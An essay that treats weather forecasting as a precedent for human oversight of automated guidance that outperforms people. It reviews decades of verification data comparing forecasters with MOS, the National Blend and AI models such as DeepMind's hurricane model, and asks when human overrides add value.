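# Weather forecasting as a precedent for human oversight of automation that outperforms people

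## How forecasters came to work with automated guidance

Weather forecasters have worked with computers since the 1950s. In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations of its motion forward in time. Early on, the results had little effect on the daily forecast. Today they are often more accurate, on average, than the forecasters who receive them. Forecasters call automated output "guidance" when they receive it before issuing a forecast. The official forecast is what the weather service publishes after forecasters have seen the guidance, and an override is a decision to issue a forecast that differs from the guidance.

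Weather services keep both the automated guidance and the official forecast, and within days they can check which was closer to the actual weather. The US National Weather Service has made this comparison nationally since 1966. Researchers can therefore measure the value forecasters add, which is the improvement of the official forecast over the best guidance available when it was made. The same record provides evidence on whether forecasters rely too heavily on guidance, whether they lose the ability to work without it, and whether their approval sometimes makes no difference. People now have the same concerns about human supervision of other automated systems, but few of those systems have sixty years of scores to test them against.

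### From hand-drawn charts to local numbers

The United States set up its joint numerical prediction unit in 1954, but the unit had little effect on everyday forecasting for about four years. In *Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970's*, Snellman (1969) dated the change to 1958, when automatic data processing became operational and the national center's 30-hour surface charts began to improve sharply.

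Forecasters adopted automated guidance gradually. At the start of the 1960s, one person did most of the work on a forecast and usually consulted the center's charts of current conditions rather than its predictions. As the predictions improved, forecasters shifted their attention to them. By 1969 the computer produced most of the center's upper-air charts, while people there still handled the surface charts and the guidance on actual weather. Snellman estimated that machine techniques accounted for less than 10% of operations in the field offices. The local forecaster added late observations and radar, worked out how mountains would affect the wind and when squall lines would arrive, and put the result into language that a farmer or a fire crew could use.

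Airlines and other aviation users already received computer forecasts of upper winds and temperatures directly, without a human forecaster's involvement. Snellman expected few other products to follow soon. He did expect the central guidance to become almost wholly machine-made, and local forecasters to move from evaluating it to accepting it and fitting it to local needs. By 1977 he was warning about what that acceptance could do to forecasters.

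In 1966, forecasters still had to translate charts of pressure and wind into local forecasts, such as tomorrow's high in Chicago. Dallavalle and Dagostaro's *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* traces how quickly this ended. Machine guidance for daily high and low temperatures arrived in April 1970. It used statistical equations that linked the observed state of the atmosphere to local temperature, and applied them to the model's prediction as if that prediction were perfect. Model output statistics (MOS) took over rain probabilities in January 1972 and temperatures in August 1973. MOS fits its equations to the model's own past output, so it can correct the model's systematic errors. If the model runs three degrees too warm in a certain valley, the fitted equation subtracts three degrees.

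With MOS, equations took over from people the skilled job of turning a large weather pattern into a number for one town. Forecasters still decided which number to issue. If MOS gave a high of 61°F, a forecaster could issue 61, or 57 if fog seemed likely to linger. Forecasters often had more than one set of guidance to choose from, and by 2004 they could consult MOS built on three different models.

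### Averages, grids and a shared first draft

A consensus is an average of several models' forecasts, and it works because the models' errors partly cancel. If one model puts a hurricane 60 miles too far east and another puts it 40 miles too far west, their average is only 10 miles too far east. A weighted consensus gives more weight to models with better records and may also correct their known biases. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official US forecasts for Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms, uses both simple and weighted consensuses. Its forecasters still decide whether to depart from the consensus for a particular storm.

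Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe a forecast cycle that begins at 12:00 UTC and ends with publication at 15:00. The 12:00 run of the main US global model does not finish until about 16:00, so forecasters work with the previous run, which software shifts to match the storm's latest position. Any fair measure of the value forecasters add has to compare their forecasts with this older, adjusted guidance, because that is what they had at the time.

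In ordinary public forecasting, the next change came by the early 2000s, when local offices were moving from typed forecasts for set places and periods to digital maps with a value for temperature, wind or rain at every grid point. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how a forecaster fills the grid from a chosen model or blend in a program called the Graphical Forecast Editor, then alters selected areas. Under a National Weather Service directive, software composes the office's text products from this database, and forecasters can still check and edit them before release. Software thus took over much of the drafting, and forecasters' decisions shifted to the earlier steps of choosing which guidance to load and where to change it.

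That editing took time and made forecasts inconsistent between offices. According to training material from UCAR, a consortium of universities for atmospheric research, work on the grids sometimes took up to four hours, and forecasts often failed to match where one office's territory met the next. There were many such borders, since the National Weather Service had 122 forecast offices (National Weather Service, 2020).

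The National Blend of Models was designed to give all forecasters the same calibrated set of grids as a starting point. It had regional forerunners. *The National Blend of Global Models, Version One* (Gilbert, Myrick and colleagues, 2016) mentions one that simply averaged raw model output with Model Output Statistics (MOS). By 2020, the Blend drew on more than 150 models and ensemble members (an ensemble is a set of runs with slight variations, used to show the range of possible outcomes), according to *Use of National Blend of Models for Forecast Consistency* (Wolyn, 2020). Offices were to adjust the Blend where a change mattered to the message of the forecast.

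Under the National Weather Service (2015) plan for the Blend, local offices kept final responsibility for the gridded forecast on all eight days, but in practice the Blend changed the default. A forecaster who does nothing now has a complete forecast, whereas a forecaster in 1960 started with a blank form. Each change to the Blend's forecast takes effort and perhaps a phone call to the neighbouring office.

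The Blend still makes errors that a local forecaster might notice. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (July 2026) announced a fix for anomalous temperature and dewpoint values. These were most notable near coasts and the Great Lakes, and between seasons. The previous major upgrade took effect on 30 April 2026.

### AI weather models

An AI weather model learns from past weather data instead of solving physical equations. On 25 February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put one into operation beside its physics-based model. Both start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines a previous short forecast with some 60 million observations. The AI model uses a coarser grid than the physics-based model, with 28 km spacing rather than 9 km, and roughly a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model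 beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July 2025 and released a second version of both systems on 12 May 2026.

The older models are still needed. According to ECMWF's newsletter, the centre's AI model depends on conventional forecasting for its starting conditions and its training data, a long reconstruction of past weather.

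NOAA, the US agency that contains the National Weather Service, launched its own set of AI-based weather models in December 2025. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) describes a 31-member AI ensemble that needs 9% of the computing power of its conventional counterpart, and a hybrid of the two that beat either alone in initial tests. AI weather prediction is still at an early stage and can be limited in extreme weather, according to FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*.

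Hurricane forecasters adopted AI models quickly. Dan Brown, NHC's operations chief, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the center began using them in late June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus products in 2026. He said specialists still judge which models best capture a given storm, blend them, and read live aircraft and satellite data for the storm's current structure. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters also provide continuity, because models can swing widely from one run to the next and people deciding whether to evacuate need a stable forecast. Forecasters also turn a track and a wind speed into a statement of hazards.

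Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, illustrates the new division of labour. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* recounts that forecasters kept close to DeepMind's model from the first advisory, while many physics-based models disagreed with it and wavered. Conventional models at first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, but the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, where DeepMind's model had put it. NHC's own blended forecast did better on the storm's strength. One storm proves little about the skill of forecasters or models, but it shows how far the job had changed since 1969, because much of the human judgment on Isaias's track went into choosing which model to follow.

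### Scoring a forecast

Whether such judgments help is a matter of scores, and the choice of score can change the answer.

Mean absolute error is the simplest measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average size of the gap between forecast and observation, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If the forecast highs are 70, 75 and 80°F and the observed highs are 72, 71 and 80°F, the absolute errors are 2, 4 and 0 degrees, and their mean is 2 degrees. Averaging the errors with their signs kept gives the bias, which here is about +0.7 degrees, a slight tendency to forecast too warm.

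An average miss of 2 degrees is poor on a tropical island and excellent in Denver in March. Skill allows for difficulty by comparing the error with that of a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

NHC's baseline for hurricane tracks is a model that uses only past storm behaviour and the current storm's characteristics, such as its motion, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official 48-hour position forecasts missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average, and the baseline missed by 190.6. Skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%.

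Forecasters' average error can rise even when their skill, the percentage by which their error is smaller than a baseline's, improves. Their average 48-hour error in a storm's wind speed rose from 10.0 knots over 2020–2024 to 13.7 knots in 2025, but the storms were also harder to forecast. The baseline's error rose from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, so skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

The choice of baseline matters even more when measuring what the human forecaster contributes. Suppose an official forecast misses by 50 miles. Its skill is 75% against a crude baseline that misses by 200 miles, but −11% against guidance that misses by 45. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures what the forecaster added to the guidance. Cangialosi and colleagues acknowledge an argument for judging forecasters against a model consensus instead of the crude baseline. They defend the crude baseline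 as a gauge of how hard a season was to forecast. Over 1990–2009, it accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, though only 23% at 120 hours.

Even comparing forecasters with guidance can overstate their skill. Dallavalle and Dagostaro explain that in the long US temperature and rain record, the "official" MOS was whichever version the data-collection software picked up, and sometimes a newer or more accurate one was available. Beating the official version is therefore weaker evidence of skill than beating the best guidance available. A fair test also has to score both sides on the same cases, because otherwise one may have had easier weather to forecast.

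Rain forecasts are usually given as probabilities, and the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so a lower score is better. For example, a forecaster might override the guidance's 50% chance of rain with 70%. If it rains, the guidance scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and the forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the guidance again scores 0.25 and the forecaster scores 0.49.

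The override will look good if it rains and bad if it doesn't, so it has to be judged over many such days. If rain falls on a fraction *p* of the days when the forecaster makes this change, the forecaster's average score is 0.49 − 0.4*p*, while the guidance's stays at 0.25. The forecaster therefore does better than the guidance only if *p* is above 0.6. With rain on seven days in ten, the forecaster averages 0.21 and has added value. With rain on five in ten, the average is 0.29, and leaving the guidance alone would have been better. The forecaster does not have to be exactly right to help, since at *p* = 0.65 the 70% forecast is a little too high but still beats 50%.

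The share of forecasts that prove correct is a poor measure of skill at predicting rare, dangerous events. For example, rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a tropical cyclone's maximum wind within 24 hours, occurred in about 10% of Atlantic forecast cases in 2025. A forecaster who never predicted it would have been right about 90% of the time, but the forecasts would have been useless. Three measures avoid rewarding this. The hit rate, or probability of detection, is the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted. The false alarm ratio is the share of predicted events that did not happen. The critical success index divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which leaves out the easy cases in which no event was predicted and none happened. It ranges from 0 to a perfect score of 1.

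Here are two imaginary forecasters facing the same ten events:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Bold | 8 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 50% | 0.44 |

The index gives the cautious forecaster a better score because it penalises a miss and a false alarm equally. A town that would much rather board up its windows twice unnecessarily than be caught unprepared once might reasonably prefer the bold forecaster.

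These scores don show how much improvement would justify paying a forecaster or staffing a night shift. Stuart and colleagues, most of them meteorologists, asked their own profession, "is editing automated forecasts really 'forecasting'?" They also asked how much skill people would have to add to justify keeping them in the process. In 1960 hardly anyone needed to ask, because there was no forecast without a forecaster. Now an automated forecast is ready before the shift begins, and if it is usually better than what the forecaster would replace it with, it is no longer obvious why the forecaster is needed.

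## When guidance is better on average

US forecasters have long improved on model output statistics (MOS) from a single model. Much of that advantage disappears when researchers compare the official forecast with an average of several models, or with guidance that software has corrected for known errors. An AI weather model has beaten the official hurricane track forecast at most lead times since 2025.

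### Added value and skill

A highly skilful forecaster can still make the guidance worse. The official forecasts of Atlantic storm positions in 2025 easily beat the crude baseline, but added value is measured against the best guidance. In the cases that Cangialosi and colleagues used to compare models, the official 48-hour forecasts missed by an average of 49.2 nautical miles and Google DeepMind's model by 41.4. The added value was 41.4 − 49.2, or −7.8 nautical miles, so on average NHC would have placed those storms more accurately by publishing the model's forecasts unchanged.

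In this section, "value" means only accuracy. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) uses "value" for the benefit people get from using a forecast, and calls accuracy, the match between forecast and observation, "quality". A forecaster who adds no accuracy may still provide value in that sense, for example by helping a county decide when to close its schools.

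In all of these comparisons, the forecaster has read the guidance before issuing anything. The official forecast therefore combines the guidance with the forecaster's changes, and the comparisons don't test an unaided person against a machine. The errors reflect this. Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, tracked forecasts at 30 US stations from July to early November 2003. In summer the average of four MOS forecasts was slightly too cool for daytime highs, and the official forecasts were also too cool, but by less. In mid-September the average became too warm, and so did the official forecasts, again by less. Forecasters were apparently starting from MOS and correcting part of an error they knew about.

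The official forecast combines unchanged guidance with guidance that forecasters have changed, so the value they add depends on how often they make changes as well as on how good those changes are. A forecaster who changes one forecast in ten, and cuts the error by one degree each time, lowers the average error by only a tenth of a degree.

Forecasters also have more time than the software. In the comparison in *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009), forecasters had at least three hours to consider the MOS forecast and could use newer observations until seven or eight hours after it arrived. When the official forecast is slightly more accurate, the newer data may be part of the reason.

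### Temperature and rain

Forecasters did well against MOS from a single model for decades. Ruth and colleagues extended the long US record, which covers about 80 stations, to early 2008. Official forecasts of highs, lows and rain one and two days ahead had generally been better than MOS, but MOS was getting close.

The forecasters' contribution was easy to see in the warm months of 2007. The main US global model had a known fault in how it handled heat passing between the ground and the air, which probably explains why MOS forecasts of overnight lows were unusually poor. The official forecasts were not visibly worse than usual.

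Individual offices also differed widely from the national averages. Over the year to September 2007, errors in official one- to three-day forecasts of daytime highs were up to 26% smaller than MOS errors at some offices in the central plains and up to 31% larger at some in the mountainous West.

Part of that western deficit comes from how the forecasts were scored. A MOS forecast is for the weather station itself, whereas the official forecast was for a point on a 5 km grid, and in the mountains that point may be well above or below the station. When Ruth and colleagues spread the MOS forecasts over the same grid and scored both sets of forecasts there, the official forecasts compared much better in the West. The difference in elevation cannot explain the whole deficit, because gridded MOS beat the official forecasts at western stations in a separate ten-month test of forecasts four to seven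 days ahead. Its lead was about the same at 121 sites that had no MOS forecast of their own.

Official forecasts of hourly temperature did relatively badly, probably because of a side effect of editing. When forecasters changed the day's high or low, local software recalculated the hourly values to fit, so the hourly MOS forecasts, which had been good, could no longer be used directly. A forecaster who improved the high or low could therefore make two dozen hourly values worse without looking at them.

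An average of several MOS forecasts is harder to beat. The 2003 figures from Baars and colleagues cover all stations and forecast periods up to 48 hours:

| | Mean absolute temperature error (°F) | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 2.35 | 0.094 |
| Average of four MOS forecasts | 2.29 | 0.090 |
| Best single MOS forecast | 2.56 | 0.093 |
| Worst single MOS forecast | 2.68 | 0.101 |

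The official temperature forecasts were 8% better than the best single MOS forecast and 3% worse than the average of the four MOS forecasts. Forecasters were slightly more accurate on first-day highs (an error of 2.04°F against 2.10°F) but less accurate on overnight lows. Their rain forecasts were slightly worse than even the best single MOS forecast.

Six hundredths of a degree is too small a difference for the public to notice. The result matters because the two methods took such different amounts of work. Forecasters at 30 offices spent part of every shift on these numbers, and the researchers matched them by averaging four MOS forecasts. The researchers calculated the average themselves, so it was not guidance in the strict sense, but anyone with the separate forecasts could have worked it out in seconds.

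*The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005) repeated the comparison over a longer period. The journal version covers 29 locations from August 2003 to August 2004, with MOS from three models. The plain average of the three matched or beat the official forecasts at nearly all locations. An average that gave more weight to whichever MOS had done better at each station beat the plain one. Forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal. UCAR's training material lists this work among the evidence for building the National Blend of Models.

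A better model can have the same effect as an average. *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) compares the accuracy of official forecasts with that of two versions of MOS, one based on the US global model and the other on the European model. Over the two years to September 2014, the official forecasts were more accurate than the US-based MOS. The European-based MOS nearly matched them on daytime highs and beat them on overnight lows and rain. The National Weather Service was not yet using the European-based version routinely, so these scores are weak evidence of how well forecasters used the guidance they had. They do show that forecasters can quickly lose their lead over guidance when MOS, an old statistical method, is applied to a better model.

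The most demanding comparison comes from the Weather Prediction Center, the national office that forecasts heavy rain and the weather several days ahead. Novak and colleagues used the threat score (also called the critical success index) to evaluate forecasts of at least one inch of rain in a day. The center's forecasters beat two US models by 20% to 40% in first-day forecasts over two decades, and the European model by 5% to 15% between 2008 and 2012.

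The main US global model's score improved from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that pace, it would still have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' current score. A similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years. The forecasters stayed about as far ahead because they built on each improvement in the models.

The forecasters had no such lead over an automated rain forecast that averaged many models and adjusted the result for bias. In 2012 the two were statistically indistinguishable at both one inch of rain and three inches, the amount the researchers used to represent dangerous rain. The automated forecast was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline.

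The temperature results are more striking because correcting for bias reversed the outcome. From 2007 to 2012, forecasters beat MOS by 4% to 5% on daytime highs three to seven days ahead, even against MOS that arrived four hours after they issued their forecasts, so newer data cannot explain their advantage. In 2012 they also beat the raw average of the European ensemble. Once software had corrected that average for its recent errors, however, it was significantly more accurate than the forecasters on days five to seven. Forecasters received the ensemble nine hours before their final deadline, and the models in their blending tool had already been corrected in the same way.

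Novak and colleagues asked whether human forecasts were no longer better than automated guidance. They warned against generalising from two weather elements and two years of data. Automated correction of wind, cloud and visibility was not yet in routine use.

### The Winnipeg test

A small Canadian experiment isolated the effect of forecasters' changes more cleanly than any of the national comparisons. In 2001 the Prairie and Arctic Storm Prediction Centre, part of Canada's weather service, stopped having meteorologists edit its forecasts for days three to five. It issued the output of a computer program called SCRIBE instead, mainly to save work. The loss looked small, because over the previous five years meteorologists had cut the average error in day-three highs by only 0.15 degrees, to 4.01, and had made the forecasts of overnight lows worse.

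The meteorologists complained even more than the public did. The centre offered to score any changes they submitted in real time, but nobody formally took up the offer for more than three years.

Dave Carlsen accepted in the autumn of 2004. He had the office's best verification scores that year and the second best the year before. From 30 September to 15 December he revised the extended forecasts for Edmonton, Calgary, Regina, Saskatoon and Winnipeg a few hours after their release. He began each day by judging how several weather models had been performing. For each city he then averaged SCRIBE's forecast with those of the models and of private companies. He usually left the temperature alone if SCRIBE was within three degrees of the average. He investigated larger temperature gaps, as well as gaps of two categories out of five for cloud and rain, and mostly moved the forecast toward the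 average.

Purcell and Carlsen, who reported the experiment, also wanted to know whether he could beat a simple automatic correction. The centre wrote one called VIPER, which colleagues said stood for "Very Idiotic but Potentially Embarrassing Routine". One of its two main rules made the sky forecast a category or two cloudier, so that it was never sunnier than a mix of sun and cloud. The other raised the day's high to nine degrees above the low whenever the gap was smaller than that. A third rule slightly adjusted the chance of rain, but the centre dropped it when it stopped helping.

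The embarrassment was real:

| Element | Carlsen: changes | Share that helped | Effect on SCRIBE's error | VIPER: changes | Share that helped | Effect on SCRIBE's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 310 | 82% | −57% | 583 | 78% | −54% |
| Temperature | 83 highs, 19 lows | 77% of highs, 42% of lows | −6% | 156 highs | 71% | −18% |
| Rain and snow | 75 | 36% | +7% | 9 | under half | +1% |
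| Wind | 8 | 38% | slight increase | 0 | – | – |
| All | 495 | 72% | −4% | 748 | 76% | −9% |

Carlsen was more selective than VIPER in changing temperatures, and a higher share of his changes to the highs helped. He still gained less because he made about half as many. About 64 of his 83 changes to the highs were improvements, compared with about 111 of VIPER's 156. When SCRIBE forecast a high within nine degrees of the low, the high was too low so often that a rule that always raised it did better than a person who waited for a good reason to raise it.

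Only 27 of Carlsen's 75 changes to the rain forecasts improved them. His score suffered most when he committed to rain on a particular day. Three to five days ahead, a modest error in a storm's speed puts the rain on the wrong day, and SCRIBE scored better by forecasting rain less often. In a 2002 survey, rain mattered most to the public and cloud least. Giving rain more weight in the score quickly cancels most of his gain on cloud.

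The share of changes that help can overstate how much a forecaster improves the forecast. Nearly three in four of Carlsen's changes helped, but he reduced the total error by only 4%. Some of his failures were large. After a few early successes with overnight lows, he had a run of changes that made the forecast much worse, and he stopped changing the lows.

The test covered one forecaster, five cities and eleven weeks, which is too little to show how forecasters in general perform. The season probably favoured both competitors, because low cloud makes autumn the worst time of year for automated guidance on the Prairies, so there was more error to remove. Carlsen also had a few extra hours. In VIPER's favour, the centre adjusted the system's rules during the test, though never retroactively.

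People also deserve part of the credit for VIPER's win, because somebody had to notice that SCRIBE forecast too much sun and too small a range of temperature, and write that down as a rule. Carlsen worked from much of the same knowledge and remarked that his own process would be easy to automate. A program could apply the office's knowledge every day, without a forecaster's hesitation over individual cases.

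### Why a known bias stops being useful

The Winnipeg result follows from simple arithmetic. An error in guidance has a steady part, the bias, and a part that varies from day to day. If the two are unrelated, their squares add up:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the day-to-day error

Suppose guidance runs 3 degrees too warm on average, and its day-to-day error has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, so a typical miss is about 5 degrees. A forecaster who knows about the bias can subtract 3 degrees every day, without knowing anything about that day's weather, and reduce the typical miss to 4 degrees, an improvement of 20%.

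Now suppose the software subtracts the 3 degrees first. The typical miss is then 4 degrees before the forecaster changes anything, and she can reduce it only by predicting the day-to-day errors, which is much harder. If nobody tells her about the upgrade and she subtracts 3 degrees out of habit, the adjustment that used to help makes the forecast 3 degrees too cool on average and raises the typical miss back to 5.

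Automatic correction takes time to learn, however, and that leaves some room for people. The method at the Weather Prediction Center kept a running estimate of each model's bias and updated it with this rule:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error

If a model with no previous bias suddenly starts running 4 degrees too warm, and the software updates once a day, its estimate of the bias reaches 2 degrees only after about 34 days and about 3.4 degrees after 90. A forecaster who spots the change in the first week can do better than the software for a month or more. By the following season, there is little left to correct. Giving more weight to the latest error would speed up the learning, but single bad days would then change the estimate sharply.

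The National Blend applies this kind of correction across the country. In a user webinar, the National Weather Service (2026) described how the blend calibrates each model against recent observations and then gives more weight to the models that have recently done better. Where there is no good analysis to check against, as with the chance of rain, experts set the weights.

In tests of its first two versions, the Blend scored about the same as the official forecasts at weather stations. It generally scored better across the grid, but those tests judged accuracy against the analysis that its developers tune it to match, which gave it an advantage. The tests are also old, and both the Blend and the way forecasters use it have changed since.

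The Blend sometimes gave odd temperatures near coasts and between seasons, and correcting them is a recent example of work passing from forecasters to software. The Blend corrects temperatures using quantile mapping. If a model's forecast for today is warmer than nine-tenths of the forecasts in a training sample, the method replaces it with a temperature warmer than nine-tenths of the matching observations. This can go wrong when today's weather is unlike the sample, so since 28 July 2026 the National Weather Service has included the current forecast in the sample. If the fix works, forecasters who had learned to correct the odd temperatures by hand will need to stop.

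### Hurricane tracks

On hurricane tracks, forecasters fell behind because a better model arrived. Cangialosi and colleagues scored DeepMind's model and the official forecast on identical cases, leaving out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms because the model's forecasts were not yet available. These are the average errors in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
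|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The model's Atlantic errors were 4% smaller than the official forecast's at 12 hours and 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The NHC report calls the lead slight over this whole range, which is fair at 12 hours but hard to justify from 24 to 72 hours. For comparison, official errors that year were 5% to 14% below the recent average, and that made for a good season. At five days the official forecast led by 3%, which means very little because it comes from 59 forecasts of only a few storms. NHC issues a forecast every six hours for each storm, so many of the 59 share the same storm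 and much of the same error.

In the eastern Pacific, the model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate for the first day and a half. After that the model was more accurate, with an error 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. Those official forecasts were the most accurate NHC had ever issued there at almost every lead time.

The forecasters beat most of their other guidance. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the official forecast missed by an average of 49.2 miles, compared with 52.5 for NHC's bias-corrected consensus. Over 2023–2025, the official forecasts were about as accurate as the best consensuses. Forecasters may have done better in 2025 because they could see DeepMind's forecast and moved part of the way toward it. The official forecast's average error lies between those of the consensus and DeepMind's model, which fits that explanation but cannot confirm it.

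Comparing forecasters with the best guidance is somewhat unfair, because people can identify the best guidance only afterwards. When the 2025 season began, DeepMind's model had no operational record at NHC. Output from some AI models also arrived too irregularly for routine use. A forecaster who copied one new model and ignored everything else would have been taking an unjustified risk, and would have deserved little credit if the forecasts had turned out well.

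That defence is weaker for 2026, when forecasters began the season knowing how well the model had done and had it in some of their consensus products. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, but was only about as accurate as the official forecasts of storm strength. Franklin's figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, so they are not exactly comparable with the 2025 table. NHC will not have full verification until after the season ends at the end of November.

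NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts from jumping about every six hours. This may explain part of the gap, though nobody has yet published an estimate of how much. Forecasters may also be giving the model less weight than its record now justifies. Their caution is understandable after careers spent watching favourite models have one good year and then a bad one, but by the second season it was making track forecasts less accurate.

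### What follows from an average

If guidance beats the official forecast on average over a fair sample, then publishing the guidance unchanged would have produced smaller errors. The evidence that guidance does better on routine temperatures several days ahead is good enough that anyone who wants forecasters to keep editing every number should have to justify it.

Some of a forecaster's edits can be worth keeping even if her edits make the forecast worse on average. Suppose she edits 1,000 forecasts. In 900 of them she makes a small change that adds a tenth of a degree to the error on average. In the other 100 she makes a large change that removes half a degree. The small changes add 90 degrees of error in total and the large ones remove 50, so the official forecast is worse than the guidance by 0.04 degrees on average. If she made only the 100 large changes, the official forecast would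 instead be better than the guidance by 0.05 degrees on average. A service that looked only at the average would lose this improvement by telling her to stop editing.

There is some evidence that real forecasters resemble this one. Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center improved on MOS temperatures by about 5% when they made small changes, and by nearer 15% when they made changes of 8°F or more. These improvements were over ordinary MOS, and Novak and colleagues wanted to see the same result against better guidance before drawing a firm conclusion.

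Sims, Young and colleagues (2020), who develop the National Blend, have a similar view of its limits. In *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events*, they report that it does well in long-term statistics. But they expected that it might not be the best guidance for every event, because a consensus keeps the average error down by avoiding extremes. A forecaster can improve on the blend in such an event only by recognising the event in advance, which Carlsen managed with cloud but not with rain.

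## Whether people do better in rare cases

When guidance is better on average, defenders of human judgment often argue that people still improve the few forecasts that matter most. Some evidence supports this. In 1976 forecasters in the western United States correctly forecast low cloud at airports far more often than MOS did. More recently, official hurricane forecasts have predicted rapid intensification better than the guidance. But both results depend on which cases the researchers counted, and forecasters have also missed some very dangerous weather that the guidance missed.

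### Three kinds of rare case

A rare case is an infrequent situation, usually a dangerous one, in which guidance may fail. An event may be rare in the climate, meaning that it seldom happens at that place and time of year. It may also be outside the training data, meaning that an AI weather model or a set of statistical equations had no similar event to learn from. Some events are damaging without being rare in either sense. Temperatures near freezing are common in a Chicago winter, but a forecast that is two degrees too warm can predict rain when an ice storm is coming.

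Events that are rare in one sense are often not rare in another. Rapid intensification is infrequent, but AI models still have plenty of past examples to learn from, and it does little harm if the storm stays far out at sea. The rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 was unprecedented there, yet GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, predicted it well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, mention as a possible reason that the storm behaved like past extremes in other regions. The model may therefore have been trained on similar events.

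These differences affect what a person could contribute. If an event is rare in the climate, forecasters have had little practice with it, and researchers have few cases on which to compare forecasters with automated guidance. If it lies outside the training data, the patterns the model learned may no longer hold. The forecaster may never have seen such an event either, but she can still reason from physics. The harm an event causes determines how much a better forecast is worth, but not whether the person or the machine will produce it.

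### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, however good its record, because the formula has no term for broken legs.

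A forecaster can be in the doctor's position. MOS might forecast a clear morning at an airport while satellite pictures show a bank of fog already drifting toward the runway. For an override to help in a case like this, four things have to be true:

1. The guidance makes larger errors in rare cases than in ordinary ones.
2. The forecaster has relevant information that the guidance lacks.
3. She recognises the case early enough to act.
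4. The forecast she issues instead is more accurate.

A large error by the automated guidance on an unusual day isn't enough reason to prefer a human forecaster, though people often argue as if it were. If the guidance misses by 8 degrees and the forecaster would have missed by 10, the guidance was still more accurate.

Meehl's example also makes exceptions look easier to recognize than they usually are. A broken leg is obvious, and everybody knows that it will probably keep someone at home for the evening. Most evidence about the weather is weaker. Very warm water under a hurricane makes rapid intensification more likely, but many storms cross warm water without intensifying rapidly. A forecaster who treats every such sign as a broken leg will often override guidance that was right. Meehl thought that formulas usually predicted better than experts, and he did not intend the example as a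 general licence for experts to overrule formulas.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI guidance fails more often outside its training data. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. For each point on a grid covering the world's land except Antarctica, they found the records for high temperature, low temperature and wind speed in each calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. Nearly all of the AI models' training data came from those years. They then scored the models' forecasts of every value in 2020 that broke the record for its place and month.

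Over 2020 as a whole, the three AI models generally did better than the physics-based model. All three beat it on wind at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. On record-breaking values, however, the physics-based model had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

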